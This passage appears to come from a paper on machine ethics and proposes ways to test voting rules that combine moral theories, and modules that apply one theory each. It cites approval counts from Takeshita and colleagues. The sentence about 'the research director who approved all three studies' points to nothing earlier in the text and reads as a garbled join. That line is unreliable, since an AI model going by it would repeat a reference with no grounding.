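Researchers could test whether voting is a good default by taking theories that share a scale, hiding the scale from the voting rule, and measuring how much expected choiceworthiness the rule loses. Small losses across realistic decisions would support using voting when the scale is unknown. If the losses were concentrated in a few high-stakes decisions, designers would know where to require human judgement. Long simulations could also show how often a system takes a series of actions that every theory ranks below another available series, as happened to the research director who approved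 all three studies.

To test the modules, experts would need to check whether each one gives the verdict its theory implies. Students working with Takeshita and colleagues approved all 12 utilitarian answers, 13 of 15 deontological ones and all 17 virtue-ethical ones, but these were everyday cases. A dilemma on which the theories disagree is a harder test. Researchers could rephrase the dilemma, add an option that no theory favours, split a theory into variants or replace the underlying model, and see whether the decision changes even though nothing morally relevant has.
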